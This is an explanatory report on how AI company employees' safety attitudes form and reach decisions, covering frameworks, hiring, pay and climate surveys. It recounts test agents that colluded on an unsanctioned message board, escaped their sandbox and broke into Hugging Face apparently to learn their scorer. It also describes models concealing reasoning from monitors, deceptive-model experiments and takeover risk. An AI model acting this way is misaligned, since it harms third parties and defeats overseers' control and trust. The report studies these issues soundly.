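# Employee attitudes and their influence on safety decisions at AI developers

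## What employee attitudes to safety are, and where they meet decisions

Employee attitudes to safety are the views that staff at AI developers hold about how dangerous their work is and how much caution it needs. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train large general-purpose AI models and offer them to the public and to businesses. Their staff usually see what a new model can do before anyone outside does, but their views of the risks can protect the public only if they influence the companies' decisions.

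Worry about AI among employees and executives does not guarantee cautious decisions. In September 2026 The Irish Times carried a New York Times report in which a dozen employees of AI companies said many of their colleagues thought the industry was building AI too fast. Some of their bosses shared the worry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". But OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, they feared antitrust trouble if they agreed a pause between themselves, and Chinese start-ups had competitive models.

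### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on hazardous industries and on teamwork. People use several of the terms loosely, so clear definitions help.

A **safety attitude** is a person's settled view of how serious the risks of the work are and how much caution they justify. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave an estimate of risk in September 2026 when he wrote that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, expressed a view about caution in saying that AI companies needed to "slow down". Two engineers could agree with Hubinger's estimate but disagree about slowing down, for instance because one expects a less careful rival to do the same work anyway.

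**Safety climate** is a group's shared perception of how much priority safety really has at work. If a team has learned that a vice-president will call about a late launch but nobody will follow up on a skipped security review, its climate is poor, whatever its members privately believe. Researchers usually measure climate by questionnaire. **Safety culture** is the set of shared values and habits that underlie the climate, which is their measurable expression. An example is engineers checking each other's changes to a sandbox (an isolated computer in which a model can run code) without being told to, even in launch week.

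**Psychological safety** is a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors or disagree without being punished. In a team that has it, an engineer who gave a model the wrong network permissions might tell everyone the next morning, because the team fixed earlier mistakes without reprimanding the people who admitted them. The term does not describe how dangerous the model is, and a very frank team can still agree to do something reckless.

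**Voice** means raising a concern with someone who has the power to act on it, inside or outside the company. For example, workers at several companies urged their top executives to pause development after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned in September 2026, The New York Times reported. An Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's warning in a private group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", but that message counts as voice only if someone in the chat could act on the concern.

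**Silence** is knowingly withholding a concern from people who could act on it. For example, a researcher who doubts a test result might not mention it in the launch meeting for fear of looking alarmist. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told a newspaper that this fear had long kept people from speaking too publicly. But he is a campaigner outside the companies and was talking about public statements, and someone who avoids reporters may still speak openly to a manager.

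An **override** is a decision to proceed despite a concern that the decision-maker has received but not resolved. For example, a security engineer asks a research director to keep a test offline until the team has fixed a flaw, but the director reads the request and restarts the test that evening. The term does not imply that the director was wrong. If she had first ordered a check that answered the engineer's concern, restarting the test would not have been an override.

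### The groups of staff

AI workers do very different jobs, even within safety. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, research teams working to make models reliable and obedient to human intent, and platform safety teams that write usage policies and act against users who break them. Staff who study what a future model might do may well rank the risks differently from staff who ban users for fraud.

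Capabilities researchers design and train the models, and they measure success by how much the models improve. Product engineers turn the models into services with launch dates. Infrastructure engineers run the computing clusters and sandboxes, and they and the security staff are often the first to notice when a model does something odd on the network. Managers set deadlines and choose which concerns go on an agenda. Executives accept or refuse risk for the whole company and also answer to investors.

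Job titles are not a reliable guide to employees' attitudes. The employees who described the group chats and private dinners to The New York Times came from several companies, but people who join such groups and then talk to a reporter are probably more worried than the average colleague. Their account is good evidence that the concern exists at these companies, but weak evidence of how common it is within each group of employees.

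### The decisions at stake and who takes them

Five kinds of decision matter most here: whether to start or pause a training run (the long computation that produces or improves a model), whether to use a model inside the company, whether to release it, how strictly to secure it, and whether to let outside evaluators examine it.

Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, but the two groups overlapped only in part. Amazon's and xAI's policies, for example, set conditions for halting deployment but not development. Anthropic has since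 rewritten its policy. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one such policy. It covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the "Critical" threshold if it brings a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

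Before a deployment, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper study. Staff also describe the planned protections and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones.

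The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. The board is the internal check on these decisions. It can reverse them, and one of its committees can demand reports and review decisions.

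| Decision | What OpenAI's rules require | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or pausing a training run | A halt to development at a Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Leadership; since August 2026, responding staff should also pause a run after some alerts |
| Internal use | Safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, if the model is High in cybersecurity | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |
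| Release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, if the model is High in any tracked area | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |
| Security controls | Limited access, regular audits and multi-person approval of changes to critical infrastructure, for High models | Management oversees them; leadership funds the work |
| Outside evaluators | Independent testing where OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and a tester is available | OpenAI; the advisory group may also seek outside opinions |

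The table's row on training has the least detail. The framework has no separate sign-off for starting an ordinary run, which presumably leaves most of them to normal research management. A later document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, goes a little further by allowing the company to approve a model for continued development and internal use, as well as release, if the remaining risk is acceptable. The company records its reasons, and the advisory group's recommendations are one input. OpenAI (2026) published that document in May 2026, describing it as a way to meet legal requirements and keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

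Under the Preparedness Framework, ordinary employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. They may also report suspected violations through the company's policy on raising concerns, one of several reporting policies and laws that cover them. Access to the information may matter as much as the right to complain, because employees can't object to a recommendation they haven't seen.

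### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own over many steps. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it with certain safeguards off to see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, an internally hosted store of software packages, from 8 July and reached the open internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI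 had meant to keep apart, had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

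Some OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After Artifactory crashed on 4 July, a security team found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI took it offline and added protections. But the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of communication between agents. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

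Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely concedes this, but its wording is inconsistent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the technical report from the same day says "could have".

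The published facts show that people at one level of the company knew something that had not become a concern at the level where people could act on it. They do not support calling this silence or override, since nothing shows that the team in May knowingly withheld its observation, or that anyone asked the July leaders to stop the tests and was refused. This account depends on what OpenAI has said. METR's researchers spent six days on the premises and saw over a thousand transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published.

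After the incident, OpenAI changed who can stop a run. In June the run had continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The rule covers only the most serious automated alerts, so an engineer worried by a trend in the logs still has to persuade someone to pause the run. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may approve a restart, and a revision of the Preparedness Framework.

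### From a view to a decision

An employee's concern has to pass through several stages to influence a company's decision, and it can be lost at any of them. An infrastructure engineer, for example, forms a view of the risks from her training, her colleagues and what she sees at work, well before she has anything to report. If an agent then reaches a website that it should not be able to reach, she will see a danger or just another bug depending partly on that view. The on-call staff on 27 June could see the message board and judged that the run could continue. OpenAI has not explained in its account whether this was because of their attitudes, their instructions or a reasonable technical judgement based on what they knew.

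An engineer who is worried may speak up or keep quiet. If she speaks up, she can talk to her manager, file a security ticket or a formal report, or eventually go to a regulator or the press. Her choice affects who hears the concern and how much of it reaches them. A manager may pass on "some odd network traffic" and leave out the part that alarmed her. The person who then decides what to do may never have met her. That person may change course, as in the pauses of 2026, or carry on with or without answering her concern.

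The engineer's colleagues notice how she is treated. A serious reply, even a negative one, gives them some reason to raise their own doubts, while quietly moving her project to another team gives them a reason not to. People also learn from what happens at other companies. After Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew worldwide attention, Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind were among those who voiced their own worries publicly within days.

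## How staff come to hold their views on safety

Nobody appears to have tracked the views of a group of AI workers from their job applications through several years of employment. Most of the evidence on how those views form comes from people's own explanations of why they hold them and why they do their work. People can be wrong about their own reasons, and those who agree to talk may not resemble their colleagues. Even so, two collections of interviews from 2026 are detailed enough to be useful.

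### Two collections of interviews

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the abilities and motivations of AI systems, published video interviews at frominside.ai with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to extinction, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said people do not know how to control a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), so probably nobody would control one.

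Palisade's selection of interviewees favoured worried speakers. According to Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits on the project's website that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who accepted were mainly people with something to say, and that a disproportionate share came from safety teams. It had released only 12 of its 22 recorded interviews when the article appeared, and just one speaker, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic. Palisade also broadly agrees with the charge Jacob Coxon made when he resigned from Anthropic, that AI companies are gambling with people's lives. The series therefore can't show how common such fears are, but it is much better evidence of the reasons frightened people give for staying or leaving.

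The journalist Jasmine Sun held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading labs, some of them friends and others acquaintances or strangers, about how they expected AI to affect the world. She described what she heard to Qureshi in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with middling grades, most of them, whatever their politics, had no idea, and they did not expect many jobs to be left. Sun also said it was not uncommon for lab researchers to see roughly a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everybody.

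Sun drew on her own social world in San Francisco, though she did not seek out worried people, and she reported impressions rather than survey counts. The recording dates from 4 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so some of her interviewees may think differently now.

### Applying and hiring

Staff opinion can differ widely between two companies even if no one has changed their mind. Suppose 1,000 researchers are qualified for a job at a lab, and half of them are very worried about AI. If 20 per cent of the worried half and 60 per cent of the rest apply, the lab receives 100 applications from worried people and 300 from the others. If it hired at random from these applicants, only about a quarter of its staff would be very worried.

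Anthropic is the clearest real case of this sorting. According to Wright's *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (2026), seven OpenAI employees left and founded it in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders were putting market share ahead of safety. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explained that the new company also held that leading on safety requires building advanced models. The company will therefore tend to attract researchers who are worried about safety and think building such models is part of the answer, while those who share the worry but think nobody should build them have good reason to stay away.

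Larger technology companies have more deliberately recruited people who are concerned about safety. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, about an open letter of June 2024, described a pattern of Meta, Google and Twitter hiring idealistic workers and telling them to build safeguards. This brings in concerned employees, but mostly in one part of the company.

Other applicants have financial motives. Sun spoke to many young workers who had sought jobs at AI labs because they feared getting stuck in a "permanent underclass" once AI does most work, and thought that only people with shares in an AI company would have any economic power. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early for jobs at labs, and had chosen dissertation topics with that in mind. Sun called the underclass talk partly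 an edgy joke, and the Berkeley figure is second-hand and covers a single cohort. Still, these accounts suggest that some recruits have a financial motive before a lab's culture can influence them.

Recruitment may also distort what leaders say. Sun suggested that an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care because many of the best researchers do. Outsiders can't easily tell how strong any of these effects is, since the labs don't publish the opinions of people they turn down and there is no record of people who never apply.

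### The job itself

An employee's job determines which evidence they see every day. In 2023 a Vox reporter heard Evan Hubinger tell his Anthropic colleagues about a version of Claude, the company's model, that he was deliberately making deceptive. It would have a public goal and a hidden one, and he wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him not to assume the answer, because training might remove simple deception only for being inefficient. Hubinger replied that if the deception vanished, the team might not have tried hard enough to produce it. Someone who spends a year on such experiments will probably see many more examples of deception than a colleague who spends the year making the same model answer faster.

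A belief about safety can also be a person's reason for staying in a job. Nanda said he would leave if he did not think his work was directly reducing the risk of extinction, according to *Superintelligenza artificiale* on the Italian site Punto Informatico. Outsiders can't easily tell how much worry leads people into safety work and how much the work then sustains their worry. Comparing safety staff with product staff doesn't settle this, because most people chose their team. A better comparison would use staff whom a company moved between teams for reasons unrelated to their views, such as a reorganisation.

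Some of the loudest warnings in 2026 came from people whose jobs were not focused on safety. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* pointed out that Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote in September, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", adding that he was not sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Sun's impression was that most people who work on capabilities care whether their models are aligned (whether they reliably act as people intend), partly because an unaligned model is very hard to sell. This evidence comes from a few individuals and one journalist's impression, but it is enough to show that some people outside safety teams worry too.

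Rank may matter as much as speciality. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. This is plausible, since executives usually read summaries of the logs that engineers read directly. But it is only the employees' opinion of their executives, who also know things that engineers don't, such as which safeguards the company is about to pay for.

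### Colleagues and status

Staff also learn which worries are sensible from the people around them. The Palisade testimonies include the claim that labs celebrate people who build models more than people who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, said silos grew there. If she is right, engineers at the company would have had fewer chance conversations with people who knew something worrying about another team's model. Both accounts come from a series of testimonies by worried people, but a lab could check the first claim against its promotions and bonuses.

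In the wider technology industry, worrying about AI carries a social penalty. Sun said the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley was "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in disaster. She also described a fashion for "vice signalling", in which start-ups win attention by sounding reckless. Mechanize, for example, promises to automate all human labour, and Cluely's slogan is "Cheat on everything". She thought this steered impressionable young people away from safety work.

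She added that it applies mainly to start-ups and their investors, and less to the AI labs, where plenty of so-called doomers work. Technical safety research has prestige there, partly because pioneers of the field such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. This is consistent with the complaint about whom the labs celebrate, because a researcher who invents a better test for deception produces something colleagues can admire and use, and arguing for a three-month delay does not.

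Close-knit groups can spread alarm as easily as calm. Qureshi described a community in which many people live together, read the same books and go to the same parties, and Sun agreed that this helps explain the community's distance from the public. In September 2026 the mood changed within days. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) described the risk of human extinction as a once-fringe obsession that everyone was suddenly talking about. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, as the column discloses.) Such a quick change may owe more to what people felt able to say than to what they believed. An engineer who had worried privately for two years before speaking up that week would look the same to outsiders as one who had just changed his mind.

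### The less careful rival

Sun heard several reasons why people build a technology they fear. The most common was hope that AI would cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from unpleasant work, which made the risk seem worth taking. A smaller group of influential people did not care whether humans stay in charge, or even preferred that AI take over, but she did not think this view was common inside the labs. She also found a widespread belief that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does, and summed up the resulting attitude as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it."

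The reasoning usually has several steps. A researcher at Anthropic, for example, assumes that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on if her company stopped competing, so her own resignation would change little. She reasons that if she stays, she can make one of the competing products somewhat safer, and she may as well earn a share of the proceeds. Nanda made a similar argument, without the point about money, when he said that these companies would not stop building such systems just because he left. Executives apply the same logic to countries when they argue that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not.

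An employee may still think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe but no longer think that caution at her own company would reduce it. Her estimate of the danger can then lose most of its practical consequences.

Several people who share the fear reject the reasoning. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Pay for researchers is also evidence against the claim that one person's departure changes nothing. Sun mentioned packages of $100 million for researchers moving between labs, and a company would be unlikely to pay that for someone it could easily replace. The claim is more convincing when it comes from a junior engineer than from a top researcher.

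Staff at every lab can tell themselves that they work for the careful one, but they can't all be right. Some may be, and a convenient belief can still be true. Someone who holds it honestly ought to be able to name what her company would have to do to change her mind.

### Seeing models fail

Direct experience should be the best influence on staff views, and in late 2026 staff had a lot of it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios. They described internal models that had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reported that the systems had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. One researcher said that if developers kept making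 models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

The companies did not dispute the problem in their replies to Axios. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Staff drew different conclusions from their experience. Some insiders told Axios that all new training should stop, while others were confident that people could always outsmart and control the models, however powerful they became. The on-call staff at OpenAI who looked at the improvised message board in June had also seen a model misbehave, but they advised letting the run continue. A failure seems to alarm people more when they already have an idea of what it might lead to.

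The timing fits the view that failures changed employees' minds. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, wrote that attitudes among the people he knew at the labs had begun to shift in June 2026, which he attributed to more persistent models and internal test results. Coxon and Clark spoke out in September, after the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at other labs. But Curran was describing his acquaintances, and much else happened in those months, including heavy press coverage. To separate the effect of the failures from the effect of everyone discussing them, a researcher would need to know what individual employees thought before they saw a given test result.

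### Responsible people in an irresponsible company

A company may be careless about safety even if many of its employees are worried and most are decent, according to an argument that people who follow AI safety have debated online. A company's owners can lose only what they have invested, so in purely financial terms bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad. A company that cared only about money would therefore accept a small risk of destroying the world to avoid a slightly larger risk of bankruptcy, even if every one of its employees would rather have risked bankruptcy.

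The argument then has to explain how the company gets its employees to go along. High pay overcomes some reluctance. Hiring can favour people who don't share the concern, or who share it but rarely speak up. The company may divide information so that few people see the whole risk. An employee who refuses alone mostly harms herself, because the company will hire a replacement, even if a somewhat worse one. All of this can happen without anyone planning it. For example, leaders could underfund the team that studies the danger until its members gradually leave. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, made a related criticism of AI companies in a 2025 interview, which 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* summed up as "locally reasonable, but globally reckless".

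A participant who works at OpenAI suggested that most people there treat their job as a job, much as the average Amazon employee has no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones. They care about money, pleasant colleagues and their families, and feel no need to settle deep disagreements with coworkers. He also said that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and that recruits from Google and Amazon had brought their old cultures with them and formed small enclaves. In his view, the people concerned about catastrophe became a smaller share of the company as it grew, without anyone suppressing their concern.

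Another participant replied that OpenAI had not started out with this indifference. The employee himself had said that many people worried about extinction refuse to join, and that those who do join often leave because they become stressed or feel sidelined. These refusals and departures filter such people out of the company, whether or not anyone intended it.

Others doubted that the staff disagree with their companies. Many employees sincerely think that keeping their own employer in business makes the world safer, because a bankrupt lab would leave its market and its political influence to someone worse. If so, they are not being overruled, and the argument is wrong about them. Even its proposer granted that it only lists possibilities and is easy to misuse. An investigator who finds no biased hiring policy can suppose that the bias works through "culture fit". If they find no evidence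 of that either, they can suppose something subtler, so past some point a company could do nothing to clear itself.

 Rapid growth, filtering and sincere loyalty can all be at work in the same company.

### Pay, equity and belief

Labs give researchers much of their pay in shares that vest in stages, so employees who leave early forfeit those that have not yet vested. Critics suspect that this money shapes what staff believe. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind partly agreed in her Palisade interview, telling viewers they should certainly distrust what she said because the lab pays her.

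Some people have clearly held on to their beliefs at great financial cost. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in vested equity, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi noted in *AI #195* in November 2026. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent while working for a company that was preparing to sell shares. These cases show that money does not decide everyone's opinion, but they are weak evidence about the people who stayed and kept quiet, whose reasons may include their equity.

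Staff who give a high estimate of the danger from AI may still be influenced by their pay. Pay could leave that estimate unchanged but make them more likely to believe that their own company is the careful one, which is a more convenient belief. It might even encourage them to talk about danger, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Newton listed marketing among the reasons why people discount AI companies' warnings.

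No published study seems to have compared AI workers' pay with their beliefs. If a study found that people with larger financial stakes were less worried, at least three explanations would be possible.

| Explanation | Why larger stakes and less worry would go together | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Less worried people take these jobs and stay in them | The difference exists before anyone starts work, and individuals change little afterwards |
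| Motivated reasoning | A large stake makes arguments for carrying on easier to accept | The same person's views change when the stake does, without new technical evidence |
| Better information | Staff with large stakes see more of the models and safeguards | Outsiders with no stake reach the same view after seeing the same material |

A single survey could not separate the influence of owning shares from other influences, because an early employee usually has more shares than a recent one, but also more experience and perhaps different reasons for joining. A better study would survey applicants before they received an offer, include those who declined, and survey all of them again every year. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 offers another way to study the question. Companies often bar staff from selling shares for some months after a listing and fix the end date in advance.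 If employees became more worried about safety soon after selling, with no new model or incident to explain the change, motivated reasoning would seem likely.

### Whether knowing more calms or alarms people

The information explanation, that calm employees may simply be well informed, is plausible. Insiders know about safeguards that frightening headlines omit, and they have watched problems disappear after more training. Kaplan's remark in 2023 drew on this kind of knowledge. He could see a technical reason why a model's lying might not persist, while an outsider would hear that the model can lie.

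Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, draws the opposite lesson from close knowledge of the technology. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, and he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee, though he was speaking only for himself. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His reasons are technical. Training produces models that pursue high scores, and penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thought the Hugging Face attack had followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control.

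Christiano has worked on safety for years, so selection applies to him as much as to the calm engineer.

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that models were becoming so good at recognising tests that developers were losing the ability to evaluate them, and that "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." If he is right, an employee who has read a hundred reassuring test reports has less evidence of safety than she thinks. But an employee who fully accepts his warning will struggle to say what result could reassure her. Records of what models do in ordinary use, where nothing indicates a test, would be more informative for both employees.

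## How safety attitudes are measured

Researchers who want to follow employees' views from hiring onwards need questions that people understand in the same way and a sound way to combine the answers. Psychologists who study factories and hospitals have worked on both for more than forty years. But their best-known questionnaires measure safety climate and psychological safety, not individual safety attitudes. For example, an engineer could honestly report that her company always puts safety first and still think its product has a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe.

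### The safety climate questionnaire

Dov Zohar first formally defined safety climate in 1980, in a study of 20 Israeli factories, according to Judge, Mosher and Simpson in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*. Workers in the same factory tended to agree with each other on his 40-item questionnaire, and inspectors tended to rate safety programmes as more effective in factories with higher scores.

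Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, used a newer questionnaire with 3,952 production workers in 36 plants. It has 16 statements about top management, such as "Considers safety when setting production speed and schedules" and "Gives safety personnel the power they need to do their job", and 16 about the worker's direct supervisor, such as "Refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule". Workers rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), and the score for each set is the average of its 16 answers.

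Several of the statements weigh safety against another company goal. Zohar and Luria argued that workers learn a company's real priorities from what happens when two goals conflict. If a supervisor tells workers to skip safety rules whenever production falls behind, they conclude that speed matters more, even if the company officially puts safety first.

The researchers handed out the questionnaires during working hours and collected them immediately. Managers could not know who had taken part, and 88 per cent of workers did. Over the next three months, observers made seven randomly timed visits to each work group and recorded how much of the behaviour they saw was safe, while an inspector audited each plant's hazards. Top-management scores correlated at 0.46 with the audits, and supervisor scores correlated at 0.38 with safe behaviour. Both correlations are useful but moderate, on a scale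 where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The supervisor scores statistically account for about 14 per cent of the variation in safe behaviour.

The separate questions about supervisors mattered because each group's view of its own supervisor accounted for the entire link between a plant's overall climate and its workers' behaviour. An AI developer that surveyed staff only about its executives could therefore miss the part of the climate that most affects daily work.

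Some of the factory statements would need little change for an AI company. For example, "production speed and schedules" could become launch dates. The statement about uncomfortable protective equipment has no obvious equivalent. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016) reports that researchers have put more than fifty variables into climate questionnaires and still haven't agreed on a measure. Some prefer general questions that allow comparison between industries, and others write questions for one industry. An AI company would learn more about itself from a questionnaire about sandboxes and model tests, but it couldn't compare the results with a chemical plant's.

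### The psychological safety scale

Amy Edmondson of Harvard noticed that hospital teams differed widely in how they treated medication errors. A nurse on one team told her that staff were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake. A nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" Edmondson then developed a scale to measure this difference and tried it on 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer (*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, 1999).

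Edmondson's scale includes positive statements, such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and one saying that members can "bring up problems and tough issues". It also includes negative ones, such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Agreeing with a negative statement is a bad sign, so researchers reverse the score. On a five-point scale, for example, an answer of 5 counts as 1. Mixing positive and negative statements helps to catch people who agree with everything. But Zohar and Luria left negative statements out of their questionnaire because workers were reluctant to answer them.

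Teams with higher psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss errors. The correlation was 0.80 when team members rated both their psychological safety and these behaviors. It fell to 0.60 when the behaviors were rated by managers outside the team who received its work. The lower figure is more trustworthy, because people who are happy with their team may rate it highly on everything.

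AI companies would have to be careful with the wording of statements about taking risks. An engineer who has just been asked about dangerous models might think "risk" means reckless experiments rather than admitting an error, and disagree with such a statement because her team is careful.

### When an average describes a group

Safety climate and psychological safety are shared by definition, so a group's average score means little unless its members roughly agree. A common check is an index called r_wg, which compares the spread of the group's answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

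r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the group's answers, which is the sum of their squared distances from the group's mean divided by one less than the number of people. The variance of random answers is σ². On a five-point scale, the squared distances from the midpoint are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so if all five answers are equally likely, σ² is their average, 2. The index is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are as scattered as random ones. Many researchers average a group's answers only if the index is at least 0.70.

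Suppose two teams of five people respond to the statement that their manager takes safety concerns seriously.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 1, 5, 5, 5, 4 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| Variance (s²) | 0.5 | 3 |
| r_wg | 0.75 | −0.5, treated as 0 |
| Share answering 4 or 5 | 80% | 80% |
| Share answering 1 or 2 | 0% | 20% |

Someone on Team B strongly disagrees with everyone else, but the teams would look equally content in a report that gave only the averages or only the share of favourable answers. The index shows that the average describes Team B poorly, but it doesn't show who is right. The person who disagrees may have a grudge against the manager, or may be the only one who has read the security logs.

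It makes sense for a safety survey to report how many people give low scores as well as the average score. *Patient safety climate profiles across time*, a study of Swiss hospital staff, reported the share of people with scores of 2 or less and treated a share above 10 per cent as a sign of a less than ideal climate. This threshold works better for departments than for small teams, because one low scorer in a team of five is already 20 per cent.

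The index also has a weakness. Zohar and Luria pointed out that nobody knows what random answers would look like, because people tend to use only part of a scale. Suppose careless respondents chose the answers 1 to 5 with probabilities of 5, 15, 20, 35 and 25 per cent. Then σ² would be 1.34 instead of 2, and Team A's index would drop from 0.75 to 0.63, failing the 0.70 test with the same answers. Longer questionnaires are less sensitive to the assumption about random answers. In *Interplay between Safety Climate and Emotional Exhaustion*, a study of fire stations with a seven-item questionnaire, a similar change of assumption lowered average agreement only from 0.96 to 0.93.

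Longer questionnaires also produce higher values of the index. If r is the index for a typical statement and J is the number of statements, the usual formula for the whole questionnaire is J·r / (J·r + 1 − r). With 16 statements, an r of only 0.25 gives 0.84, which is the median Zohar and Luria reported for their plants' views of top management. If they used this formula, the variance of answers to a typical statement was only about a quarter lower than that of random answers. In *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources*, agreement within companies averaged 0.93 on 16 statements about safety climate but 0.57 on five statements about production pressure. The workers probably did agree less about pressure, but part of the gap comes from the shorter questionnaire.

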